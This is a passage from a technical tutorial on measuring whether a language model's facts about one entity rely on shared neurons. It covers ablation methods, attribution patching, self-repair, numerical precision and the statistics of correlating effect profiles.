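A researcher who tests only Jordan cannot tell whether a result is specific to Jordan or holds for the model in general. Yona and colleagues tested 200 candidate entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of them, suppressing the cell damaged recall of its own entity without destabilising the model. The other 69 failed this check, so a study of one entity could have found either result.

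A moderate design might use 50 Nobel laureates and 50 cities, with four known facts about each. Two wordings per fact and one non-factual continuation make nine prompts per entity, or 900 in all. The same-relation control needs no extra prompts, because the prompts about other laureates and cities serve as that control. Testing each of 50,000 neurons on every prompt would take 45 million ablated runs, so a sensible start is a pilot with ten entities, which would take 4.5 million.

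Each entity then contributes six pairs of facts, which makes 600 correlations. Pairs from one entity share profiles, as Jordan's did, so it is safer to average the correlations for each kind of pair within an entity and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between entities.

Requiring the model to know all four facts favours famous entities, and Yona and colleagues saw their clearest results for popular ones. The researcher should therefore report how many entities the filter removed and include some that only just pass it. If sharing appears only among the most famous laureates, an average over all 50 would hide that.

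## Ablating one neuron at a time

Once the prompts are ready, the researcher can measure each neuron's effect on each fact. For neuron i and fact A,

effectᵢ(A) = log p(A, with neuron i at its average) − log p(A).

A negative effect means the neuron was helping the model reach the answer, and a positive effect means it was hindering the model.

### The procedure

1. Choose a reference set of names, run the model on them, and average each neuron's activation on the last name token. Call this average h̄ᵢ.
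2. Run each prompt about the entity with nothing changed, and record log p(A) for its answer.
3. Run the prompt again. When the model reaches neuron i, replace its activation hᵢ on the last name token with h̄ᵢ. Leave all other neurons and token positions alone.
4. Let the later layers and tokens run as usual, record the new log p(A), and subtract the value from step 2.
5. Restore the neuron, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every neuron and every fact.

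The output is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each fact. Each column is one effect profile.

The replacement has to come after the activation function σ, because the output of σ multiplies the neuron's output vector. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two numbers, passes one through σ and multiplies the result by the other. In these models, the product is the right number to replace. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also intervened on it in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models.

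A dry run that replaces each activation with its own value hᵢ catches most coding mistakes. Every effect should be zero, so a nonzero one comes from a bug or numerical noise.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero, so it measures everything the neuron contributes, including any constant amount it adds regardless of the name. The later layers were trained with this constant present, so removing it can damage the answer even if the neuron carries no information about Jordan.

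Mean ablation leaves the constant in place and measures only what sets Jordan apart from the reference set.

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, such as another athlete's name. It measures what would happen if this one neuron responded as though the name were someone else's. Each replacement is a value the neuron really takes, while an average may not be. For example, a neuron that is at 0 for half of all athletes and at 4 for the other half has an average of 2, a value it never takes. However, resampling makes the results noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the results varied substantially from one draw to the next.

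For a single neuron, mean and resample ablation should give similar results if they use the same reference set. Write f(h) for the log probability of the answer when the neuron's activation is h. The average of f over many resampled values is approximately

f(h̄) + ½ f″(h̄) Var(h),

where f(h̄) is the result of mean ablation and Var(h) is the variance of the activation over the reference set. The second term is small when the answer responds almost linearly to the neuron. So the two descriptions of the Jordan experiment probably differ more in their choice of athletes than in their method.

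The choice of ablation method matters more when many neurons change at once. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a randomly chosen half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and to 48% with zero ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% when the replacement values were resampled from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Thousands of unrelated signals from unnatural inputs can easily do that much damage together, so this result is not a reason to avoid resampling one MLP neuron from another athlete's name.

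### How the reference set changes the meaning

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average over athletes can have a very different effect from replacing it with its average over general text. Suppose a neuron that responds to basketball players has an activation of 6.0 on " Jordan".

| Replacement | Value | Change in activation | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0 | −6.0 | Nothing |
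| Average over general text | 0.5 | −5.5 | What the neuron adds to any text |
| Average over athletes | 3.0 | −3.0 | "Is an athlete" and part of "plays basketball" |
| Average over basketball players | 5.5 | −0.5 | "Plays basketball" |

The last row would be a poor choice for finding the neurons that supply Jordan's sport, because ablation would barely change their activations. The average over athletes has a milder version of the same problem. If a third of the athletes play basketball, a neuron that fires only for basketball players keeps a third of its signal after ablation.

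Averaging over general text has the opposite problem, because it can make a neuron look shared when it stores nothing specific to Jordan. Some neurons may only mark the name as an athlete's, which makes the model more likely to predict sports, leagues and teams. Replacing such a neuron's activation with its general-text average would hurt the model's recall of several facts about Jordan. The average over athletes is therefore the better main choice for this test. Comparing its results with those from general text shows how much of any apparent sharing comes from what all athletes have in common.

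Whichever set the researcher chooses, they should use it for every fact about an entity. Otherwise the ablation would change the same neuron differently for each fact.

### The baseball neuron

Google DeepMind found a neuron in Pythia 2.8B, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), that shows how much the replacement value matters. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it fires more strongly for the baseball player about 89% of the time. It makes "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely through head 20 in layer 16.

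The team measured the model's loss, defined as the average of −log p for the correct answer, on baseball players. The loss was 0.167 in the unmodified model, 0.284 with mean ablation and 0.559 with zero ablation. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.57 for the correct answer. Zero ablation raised the loss more than three times as much as mean ablation did.

A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. As log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the three probabilities are 1.70, 1.11 and 0.29, so mean ablation lowers the log-odds by 0.59 and zero ablation lowers them by 1.41. If the log-odds respond linearly to the neuron's activation, the average that the team substituted was about (1.41 − 0.59) / 1.41, or 58%, of the neuron's usual activation on a baseball player. More than half of zero ablation's effect would then come from removing output that the neuron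 also produces, on average, for the reference names.

In part, the neuron amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input and output vectors point in partly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.456. But when Google DeepMind removed that direction and two related ones from the input weights, the neuron still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify.

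It also fires outside baseball, for instance on "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" and on " goal" in "goalkeeping". An average over general text would include contexts like these, unlike an average over athletes' names.

### Why not accuracy?

The test compares changes in log probability because accuracy can miss small effects. When Google DeepMind ablated the paths between layers, accuracy responded less than continuous measures did, and the problem is worse for single neurons. Accuracy on a single prompt is either 1 or 0, so nearly every neuron would appear to have no effect. If a whole column of the table is zero, its correlation with any other column is undefined.

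Some studies use the logit difference instead. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of one chosen alternative. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, prefer log probability because the logit difference depends on an alternative that may not mean much when several continuations are plausible. For "1984", a researcher could choose 1985, 1992 or a word that is not a year, and might get a different effect profile each time.

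Log probability has a complication of its own. If z is the logit of each token,

log p(A) = z(A) − log Σ exp(z),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ablating a neuron can therefore lower log p("basketball") by raising the score of "football", without changing the score of "basketball" at all. Recording z(A) alongside log p(A) costs nothing and separates the two cases.

### What it costs

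Pythia's MLP layers are four times as wide as its residual stream, so each has 4 × 2,560 = 10,240 neurons. Layers 2 to 6 have 51,200 neurons in total. Ablating each one separately for nine facts takes 460,800 runs, plus nine runs with nothing ablated.

The experiment takes little computation because the prompts are short. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 84 billion for a 15-token prompt in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The whole experiment needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about six and a half minutes, although higher precision and overheads would slow it down. The altered stream on " Jordan" is the same in all nine prompts, so the model can reduce the work further by reprocessing the name only once per neuron.

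The number of runs grows quickly in larger designs. Resampling from 64 athletes would raise it to 29.5 million. A design with 900 prompts, such as the one with 50 laureates and 50 cities, needs a hundred times as many runs as the Jordan experiment and would take about 11 hours at the same speed. Testing neurons at every token position would require even more runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

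### The gradient shortcut

A gradient can estimate all of these effects at once, because the change that each ablation makes to the residual stream, (h̄ᵢ − hᵢ)vᵢ, is known in advance. Let g(A) be the gradient of log p(A) with respect to the stream on the last name token, just after the neuron's layer. It points along the readout direction for fact A, and its length gives how fast the log probability changes in that direction. To a first approximation,

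effectᵢ(A) ≈ (h̄ᵢ − hᵢ) × (vᵢ · g(A)).

For example, if the activation is 2.0, its average is 0.5, and vᵢ · g(A) is 0.04, then the estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.04 = −0.06. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every neuron on one prompt, so nine forward and nine backward passes replace the 460,800 ablated runs. This method is called attribution patching.

The approximation is most accurate for small changes. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 0.90. If ablation lowers its logit by 0.1 and leaves the others alone, the estimated and true effects are both −0.010. If ablation lowers the logit by 3, the estimate is −0.30 but the true effect is −1.07. The approximation therefore tends to be inaccurate for the strongest neurons, which have the most influence on a correlation.

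Kramár and colleagues describe two other ways in which it misses important components. One occurs when a later function is flat at the current activation but not further away. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change makes no difference, but a large one might. The gradient is then close to zero even though the true effect is not.

The other problem is cancellation. Suppose a neuron helps the answer by 1.0 along one path through the network and harms it by 0.9 along another, so its true contribution is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the harm by about a tenth, the estimate falls to zero. To reduce this, the team repeated the backward pass with the gradient through one layer removed each time, then averaged the absolute estimates. This works for ranking neurons by importance, but it discards the signs that a signed correlation needs.

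Kramár and colleagues tested this shortcut, attribution patching, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One test covered MLP neurons on a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country. Attribution patching found the most important neurons with less compute than any alternative they tried, except their own refinements of it. But they evaluated only the ranking of neurons, not the sizes of the estimates, which correlations depend on. They also patched in activations from a contrasting prompt, and only speculate that the results carry over to mean ablation.

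A later paper, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), compared the sizes of estimated and true effects for the five components that mattered most. On factual recall, the average error in five models was 42% to 69% of the full range of true effects. On a task that requires choosing between two names in a sentence, it was 15% to 22%. These figures appear to describe attention heads, which are much larger components than neurons. Zhang and Wang also derived a correction for curvature, which reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for MLP neurons measured after σ. They interpret this as a sign that the response to such neurons is already close to linear. The small reduction is consistent with that interpretation, but also with errors that the correction cannot remove.

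The most relevant evidence comes from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which tested MLP neurons in models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. It found that on a given prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many neurons. The paper's method measures the effects of a small sample of neurons exactly, then adds the median error to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. It uses the remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, the total error on factual prompts was 1.2% of the total of all true effects. This error was 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

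Adding the same error to every neuron's estimated effect would not change a signed correlation. Errors that vary between neurons matter more, especially if they vary in the same way for two facts, because they could then create a correlation that isn't there. One could check for this by exactly ablating a few hundred neurons per layer, some chosen at random and some for their large estimates, and seeing whether the true effects and the estimates give similar correlations. For a single entity in a model the size of Pythia 2.8B, exact ablation takes so little compute that the estimates are unnecessary.

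### Self-repair

Exact ablation also has problems, the best known being self-repair by later parts of the model. McGrath and colleagues observed it during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less.

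Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour after ablating single attention heads. They compared how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

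Some self-repair is a by-product of normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If ablation makes the stream smaller, everything left in it has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the stream shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resampling, which is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

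Ahmad and colleagues offer a different account of the rest. They argue that the later neurons don't react to the loss at all, because they were already pushing against the ablated neuron in the intact model. When its signal goes, so does their opposition. The team tested this on a task in which four models judged statements true or false, by moving one or two key neurons in steps from their normal activation to the value they take for the opposite statement. If the later neurons switched on only after a loss, their contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped. Instead it changed along a nearly straight line,

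contribution = baseline + γ × dose,

where the dose runs from +1 for the normal activation to −1 for the opposite one, and γ is negative for a neuron that opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Swapping an activation for its opposite need not shrink the stream, which may be why. The evidence covers one task with a one-word answer, and the team chose components whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth.

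If this account also holds for recall, the measured effect of ablating a neuron is the neuron's own contribution minus the opposition it triggers in later layers. The gradient passes through those same layers, so it includes the opposition too. Close agreement between the gradient shortcut and exact ablation is therefore not evidence that self-repair is absent.

A better check is to ablate the neuron while holding the outputs of all later layers on " Jordan" at their original values. If the effect grows, those layers were compensating for the ablation, and if it shrinks, they were using the neuron's output to help produce the answer. This check does not cover compensation at the tokens after the name.

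Repair would leave the correlations unchanged if it removed the same share of every neuron's effect on a fact, but it would lower them if that share varied from neuron to neuron, and differently for each fact. None of these three studies ablated single early MLP neurons on a name, so the size of the problem for this test is unknown.

### Redundancy

Ablating one neuron at a time can also miss two neurons that are redundant. Suppose neurons P and Q each add one unit of "basketball" to the stream, and a later neuron subtracts anything above one unit. Ablating either P or Q alone leaves the total at one unit, but ablating both reduces it to zero, and the model loses the fact. The gradient doesn't reveal them either, because the later neuron cancels the effect of a small change to P or Q.

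This could make a test for sharing misleading. If P and Q both supported every fact about Jordan, their effects would be close to zero in all nine profiles, and the correlations would depend on other neurons and on noise.

Redundancy shows up when ablating two neurons together has a different effect from the sum of ablating each alone. In models where two neurons accounted for most of the true-or-false judgement, Ahmad and colleagues similarly found that small changes to both at once moved some later components by more than the two separate changes added together. Testing every pair among 51,200 neurons would take about 1.3 billion runs per fact, so in practice researchers have to ablate larger groups.

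### Saturated answers

When the model is almost certain of an answer, measuring effects in log probability shrinks them and exaggerates the differences between strong and weak neurons. At a probability of 0.999, lowering the log-odds by 0.1 changes the log probability by about −0.0001, while lowering them by 5 changes it by about −0.14. The second change is 50 times as large in log-odds but about 1,300 times as large in log probability. A few strong neurons could then determine the whole correlation.

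Saturation may be distorting the effect profile if the answer has a probability p close to 1 and the profile has a handful of large values and almost nothing else. If the profile looks much more even in log-odds, saturation is the likely cause, and log-odds are the better measure for that fact. The code should calculate 1 − p by adding up the probabilities of all the other tokens, because subtracting p from 1 loses most of the useful digits when p is very close to 1.

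### Rounding error

Many researchers run models in 16-bit precision to save memory, but this is too coarse to measure the effect of ablating one neuron. For a logit between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are about 0.016 apart in the common float16 format and 0.125 apart in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. An effect of −0.005 can therefore vanish or come out several times too large. In 32-bit precision, the gap is about 0.000002.

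Rounding error makes many effects exactly zero and the others cluster at evenly spaced values. Repeating the same ablations with a different batch size also gives slightly different results, because the processor may add the numbers in a different order. If those differences are as large as a typical effect, most of the profile is noise, and its correlations with other profiles will usually be too low.

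Even 32-bit precision may leave some error in measurements this small. Zhang and colleagues used it to compute their exact effects. When they recalculated the final step in 64-bit precision, their method's advantage on Gemma-2-9B fell from 17–26% to 10–23%.

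## Correlating the effects and setting baselines

The table of ablation effects has one column, or effect profile, for each fact. To test for sharing, the researcher has to measure how alike two columns are, and the usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Write aᵢ for neuron i's effect on fact A and bᵢ for its effect on fact B, with ā and b̄ for the averages over all the neurons tested. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

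The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. The average effects are usually close to zero, so a neuron raises r if ablating it moves both answers in the same direction and lowers r if it moves them in opposite directions. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so if every effect on "1984" doubled, r would stay the same.

### One neuron can decide the result

The formula adds up products, so a neuron whose effects are ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. An illustration with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose the effects of 51,200 neurons on two facts are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. For each fact, the squared effects add up to about 51,200 × 0.01² = 5.12. Now add one neuron that lowers both log probabilities by 5 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so 5 nats divide a probability by about 148.) This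 neuron adds 25 to the numerator and 25 to each sum in the denominator, so

r ≈ 25 / (25 + 5.12) ≈ 0.83.

If ablating the neuron lowers both log-probabilities by 0.5 instead, r ≈ 0.25 / (0.25 + 5.12) ≈ 0.05, although the two facts still share exactly one neuron and ablating it still cuts each probability by 39%.

Real single-neuron effects can be even smaller. Mean-ablating Google DeepMind's baseball neuron raised the average loss on baseball players by 0.117. If a neuron had that effect on two facts, r would be 0.003 with the same noise, but 0.21 if the noise were ten times smaller. The correlation therefore depends as much on the noise in thousands of unimportant neurons as on the shared neuron.

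*Robust Correlation Analyses* (Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet, 2013) uses Anscombe's quartet to illustrate the general problem. The quartet is four small datasets that all have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. One is an ordinary cloud of points around a line, one is a curve, one is a perfect line with a stray point, and one has no relationship except for a single distant point. Resampling the points does not protect enough against this, since the bootstrap interval for the last dataset was 0.75 to 0.95.

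Pernet and colleagues favour methods that remove outliers or give them less weight. In *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis*, Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012) object that one such method often misses real relationships, and that a purely statistical definition of an outlier ignores what the data mean. The second objection is particularly relevant here, because a neuron with very large effects on both facts may be what the researcher is looking for.

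It is better to keep such neurons and show how much they affect r. Each neuron's contribution to r is its product divided by the denominator, and these contributions add up to r. The researcher can list the 20 largest contributions, then recalculate r without the 1, 10 and 100 neurons with the largest effects on either fact. They should not choose the neurons to drop by their products, because dropping the largest positive products would lower r even in pure noise.

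A scatter plot shows the same thing faster and can reveal curves or separate clusters that a list would not show. Most of the 51,200 points will overlap near zero, so the plot should show density there and label the extreme neurons. Nine facts need only 36 plots, one for each pair. With hundreds of pairs, the researcher can plot a random sample, plus the pairs with the highest and lowest correlations.

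### Ranks, magnitudes and the top neurons

Three other measures help to show what a Pearson correlation is made of.

Rank correlation, also called Spearman's correlation, replaces each effect with its rank from lowest to highest, then applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. This limits the influence of a single extreme neuron, because the neuron with the largest effect gets the same rank however large that effect is. Many extreme neurons can still raise the result, as Saccenti (2023) demonstrates in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*. The drawback for this test is that ranks give thousands of neurons that do almost nothing the same weight as the few that matter.

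Magnitude correlation applies the Pearson formula to the absolute values of the effects. For example, four neurons might have effects of −0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0 on one fact and −0.3, +0.3, 0 and 0 on another. The signed correlation is 0 because the second neuron helps one fact and hinders the other, but the magnitude correlation is 1 because the same two neurons matter for both.

Top-k overlap compares only the k neurons with the largest effects on each fact, regardless of sign. The Jaccard index divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. If m neurons are on both,

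J = m / (2k − m).

Two lists of 100 that have half their neurons in common therefore give 50/150, or 0.33, which is lower than many readers would expect.

The next table gives approximate values for four invented cases. In each, all the other neurons have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| What the two facts share | Pearson | Rank | Magnitude | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
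| One neuron, −5 on both | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| One neuron, −0.5 on both | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 100 neurons, −0.1 on both | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 neurons, −0.1 on A, and half −0.1, half +0.1 on B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

In the third case, the two facts depend on the same 100 neurons, yet the Pearson correlation is only 0.16 and the rank correlation is almost zero. The magnitude correlation is even more sensitive than the Pearson correlation to a single neuron with a huge effect, so it needs the same checks.

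Every report of this test should include signed and magnitude correlations. Top-k overlap is worth adding to test whether the most important neurons are the same, preferably for several values of k, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, so that the result doesn't depend on one cutoff. Rank correlation is mainly useful for checking whether a high Pearson value reflects a broad trend or a few neurons.

Overlap should also be reported with the value expected by chance, which is about k/(2N − k) for two random lists of k neurons out of N. With 100 neurons out of 51,200, this is 0.001, so almost any real overlap will exceed it. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applies the same formula to circuits, which are sets of connections said to explain a model's behaviour. Mahale compared circuits that different analysis settings had found for the same task in GPT-2 small. The average overlap was about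 45 times the chance value, but the median pair had only 4% of their connections in common.

### The ceiling

Even two measurements of the same fact will not correlate perfectly. If Jordan's basketball profile correlates at 0.45 with the profile from another wording of the same fact, we should not expect it to correlate at 0.9 with the profile for his draft year. Correlations between different facts should therefore be judged against the correlation between wordings, which serves as a ceiling.

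The reason is called attenuation. Suppose each measured effect is a true effect plus noise that is unrelated to anything else. The noise adds to the variance of both profiles but, on average, adds nothing to the sum of products in the numerator, so it pulls r towards zero. The reliability of a profile is the share of its variance that comes from true effects. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) give the resulting formula:

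observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

For example, if the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, the observed correlation will be about 0.27 (0.60 × √(0.50 × 0.40)). If both reliabilities were 0.10, two facts with identical true profiles would correlate at only 0.10.

Testing more neurons doesn't remove the attenuation. A larger sample only estimates the attenuated correlation more precisely, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) explain in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. Measuring a profile more than once makes it more reliable, a remedy that Spearman (1910) discussed in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*. If one wording has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two equally reliable wordings has 0.67 and the average of four has 0.80, provided that their noise is independent.

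The correlation between two wordings estimates the reliability of each if both are about equally noisy. Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B) then estimates the true correlation. With an observed r of 0.27 and the reliabilities above, this recovers the true correlation of 0.60.

When reliabilities are low, the correction can produce impossible correlations above 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.35 with two reliabilities of 0.30 gives a corrected value of 1.17. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* shows the same problem in brain imaging, where predictions exceeded the ceiling in 17.4% of the combinations of task and person. The five people with the least reliable measurements accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that the study had underestimated their ceilings. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating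 Correlation Coefficients*, also warns against comparing corrected correlations directly with uncorrected ones or using them in significance tests. Researchers should therefore report the raw value and both reliabilities alongside any corrected value.

### What counts as noise

The researcher wants to know how much a neuron matters for Jordan's sport, but one prompt shows only how much it matters for one sentence about his sport. Any part of the effect that is specific to that sentence counts as noise, even though ablating the same neuron on the same prompt twice would give the same result apart from rounding errors.

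*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this kind of variation by calculating the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for many inputs from the same task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its average effect. When the effects were estimated from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The study measured connections rather than neurons, and its tasks did not involve recalling facts about people, so it shows only that the variation can be large.

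The amount of noise depends on what the researcher varies. Comparing two wordings that differ only after " Jordan" captures only the variation after the name. A different opening, such as "Note:" instead of "Fact:", would also change the activations on the name and might give a lower ceiling. The researcher should report which of these they varied, because a profile's reliability is hard to interpret otherwise.

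Errors that affect both facts in the same way can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. Saccenti and colleagues work out this case for two measurements. If the true correlation is zero and the shared error has half the variance of the true effects, the observed correlation is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. In the ablation test, an error in a neuron's reference average would behave partly like this, because it changes the size of the replacement for every fact. With 1,500 athletes the problem is slight, because the average is typically off by about 1/39 of the neuron's standard deviation across names. With 20 athletes, it would typically be off by more than a fifth of that standard deviation. Errors shared by two wordings would make the ceiling too high for the same reason.

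The overlap between top-k lists has a ceiling too. Méloux and colleagues rebuilt their circuits from resampled data and from paraphrased prompts, and found average Jaccard indices of 0.56 and 0.80 respectively. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Chen and colleagues found much less agreement between wordings of individual facts. In GPT-2, even the facts they classed as consistent averaged 0.21 to 0.29, depending on the method and threshold. Méloux and colleagues average over many inputs before choosing connections, which may explain part of the gap. A top-k overlap of 0.2 between two wordings of a single fact would not be surprising, and we would hardly expect two different facts to overlap more.

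### Two floors

A correlation also needs a lower baseline, the value that would appear if the two facts had nothing particular in common. One way to find it is to keep fact A's profile fixed, shuffle fact B's effects among the neurons, and recalculate r. With 51,200 neurons, about 95% of shuffles give a signed correlation between −0.009 and 0.009. This baseline is so low that we learn little from a correlation that exceeds it. The illustrative correlation of 0.83 is far above the baseline and correctly reflects one shared neuron, but it doesn't show that sharing is widespread.

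The shuffling should stay within each layer, because differences between layers can create a correlation. Saccenti gives an example with two groups of 100 points, one centred on 40 and the other on 43. The two variables were practically uncorrelated within each group, but merging the groups gave a correlation of 0.76.

For neurons, this mostly affects the magnitude correlation, since layers can differ in the typical size of their effects. Suppose the effects are independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for half the neurons and 0.03 for the other half. The signed correlation is zero, but the magnitude correlation is about 0.26. If the two halves are different layers, shuffling within layers preserves the 0.26 and so gives the right floor. Shuffling across all the neurons would give a floor of zero and make the 0.26 look like shared recall.

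Mahale had a similar problem. Across circuits of all sizes, the discovered circuits led to conflicting descriptions of the model more often than random ones did (73% versus 68%). When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the discovered circuits did so less often than the random ones (27% versus 42%).

Shuffling doesn't solve a problem specific to ablation, which changes a neuron's activation on " Jordan" by the same amount whatever the model predicts next. A neuron whose activation changes a lot therefore tends to have large effects on every prediction, even if its output vector aligns randomly with each readout direction. If the changes and alignments followed independent normal distributions centred on zero, the signed correlation would be zero but the magnitude correlation would be about 0.39. Shuffling whole effects would not reveal this correlation because it breaks the link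 between the effects and each neuron's activation.

A non-factual continuation is a much better way to measure how much two profiles correlate just because they follow the same name. The profile for "Michael Jordan walked into the", scored on "room", uses the same neurons and the same changes in activation. If basketball and 1984 have a magnitude correlation of 0.40 with each other and about 0.40 with "room", the two facts have no more in common than any two predictions after the name. Several continuations are better than one, because "room" might depend on some unusual neurons.

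When the facts correlate with each other more than with "room", a partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for the general disturbance. For facts A and B and continuation C, it is

(r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)].

Suppose the two facts correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.50 with "room". The partial correlation controlling for "room" is then 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. This adjustment is rough because noise in the profile for "room" leaves some of the general disturbance in the result.

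### Neurons are not independent entities

The standard confidence interval for a correlation r across 51,200 neurons is very narrow, usually within about 0.01 of r. It assumes the neurons are independent observations, but they aren't. Neurons in layer 2 influence neurons in layer 5, and neurons with similar output vectors tend to have similar effects.

A more basic problem is that even if all 51,200 neurons were independent, they would describe the model's recall of only one person. To learn whether the model uses the same neurons for several facts about people in general, the researcher needs a sample of people, and the sample size is the number of people tested.

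For example, if the correlation between field and birth year averages 0.15 across 50 laureates, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√50, or about 0.028. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.21. The interval would be about the same width whether the model had 50,000 neurons or a million. A single laureate might easily have a correlation of −0.1 or 0.4.

A bootstrap gives such an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The researcher draws 50 laureates at random with replacement, averages their correlations, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Every draw should keep each laureate's correlation together with its floors and ceilings, so that the researcher can also calculate an interval for the difference between the correlation and its floor.

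Pairs of facts need similar care, because Jordan's 36 correlations come from only nine profiles and are therefore dependent. Mahale had the same problem with pairs of circuits and resampled the analyses that produced the circuits, never the pairs. For Jordan, the researcher would draw nine facts with replacement and recalculate the average correlation over the pairs they form. If a draw includes the same fact twice, the researcher leaves out the pair it forms with itself, because its correlation is automatically 1. Nine facts are few for a bootstrap, so it also helps to drop each fact in turn and average the remaining 28 pairs. If the average changes a lot when one fact is missing, that fact's profile is worth checking.

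A researcher may also want to generalise to new entities and new kinds of fact at once. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, deal with the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers want results that hold for new people and new images. They found that resampling both at the same time counts the measurement noise three times and makes the interval too wide. Their correction, applied to entities and relations, is approximately

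variance = 2 × (variance from resampling entities + variance from resampling relations) − variance from resampling both.

If the three variances were 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.0026, the corrected variance would be 0.0014. The standard error would then be 0.037, compared with 0.051 without the correction.

This only works if every entity has the same relations and there are enough of them. With four relations, one draw in 64 would consist of the same relation four times, leaving no pairs of different relations. A design with four facts per person can support a conclusion about those four relations in new people, but not about facts in general. Testing more people or relations doesn't make the result apply to other models.

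### Reporting checklist

- The signed and magnitude correlations for every pair of facts, and the number of neurons tested.
- Top-k overlap for several values of k, with the chance values, and the rank correlation where a few neurons dominate.
- Scatter plots, the 20 neurons that contribute most to r, and r without the 1, 10 and 100 neurons with the largest effects.
- The correlation between wordings of each fact, what differed between the wordings, and the raw value beside any corrected one.
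- The floors from within-layer shuffling and from at least two non-factual continuations.
- The number of entities and relations, the spread between entities, and an interval from resampling entities and facts rather than neurons or pairs.

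## What low, moderate and high correlations imply

A low correlation doesn't show that the model keeps two facts in separate neurons. Suppose the effects on Jordan's sport and his draft year correlate at 0.05. The two facts could still share every neuron, because a neuron's effect depends both on the vector that its ablation adds to the stream and on how the rest of the model processes that vector for each question.

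### What the signed correlation measures

The following derivation is made here rather than taken from a published study. It makes three assumptions:

- The prompts share all their text up to and including the name, so each neuron has the same activation for both facts.
- The first-order approximation holds, so each effect is proportional to the change in the stream.
- All the neurons are in one layer.

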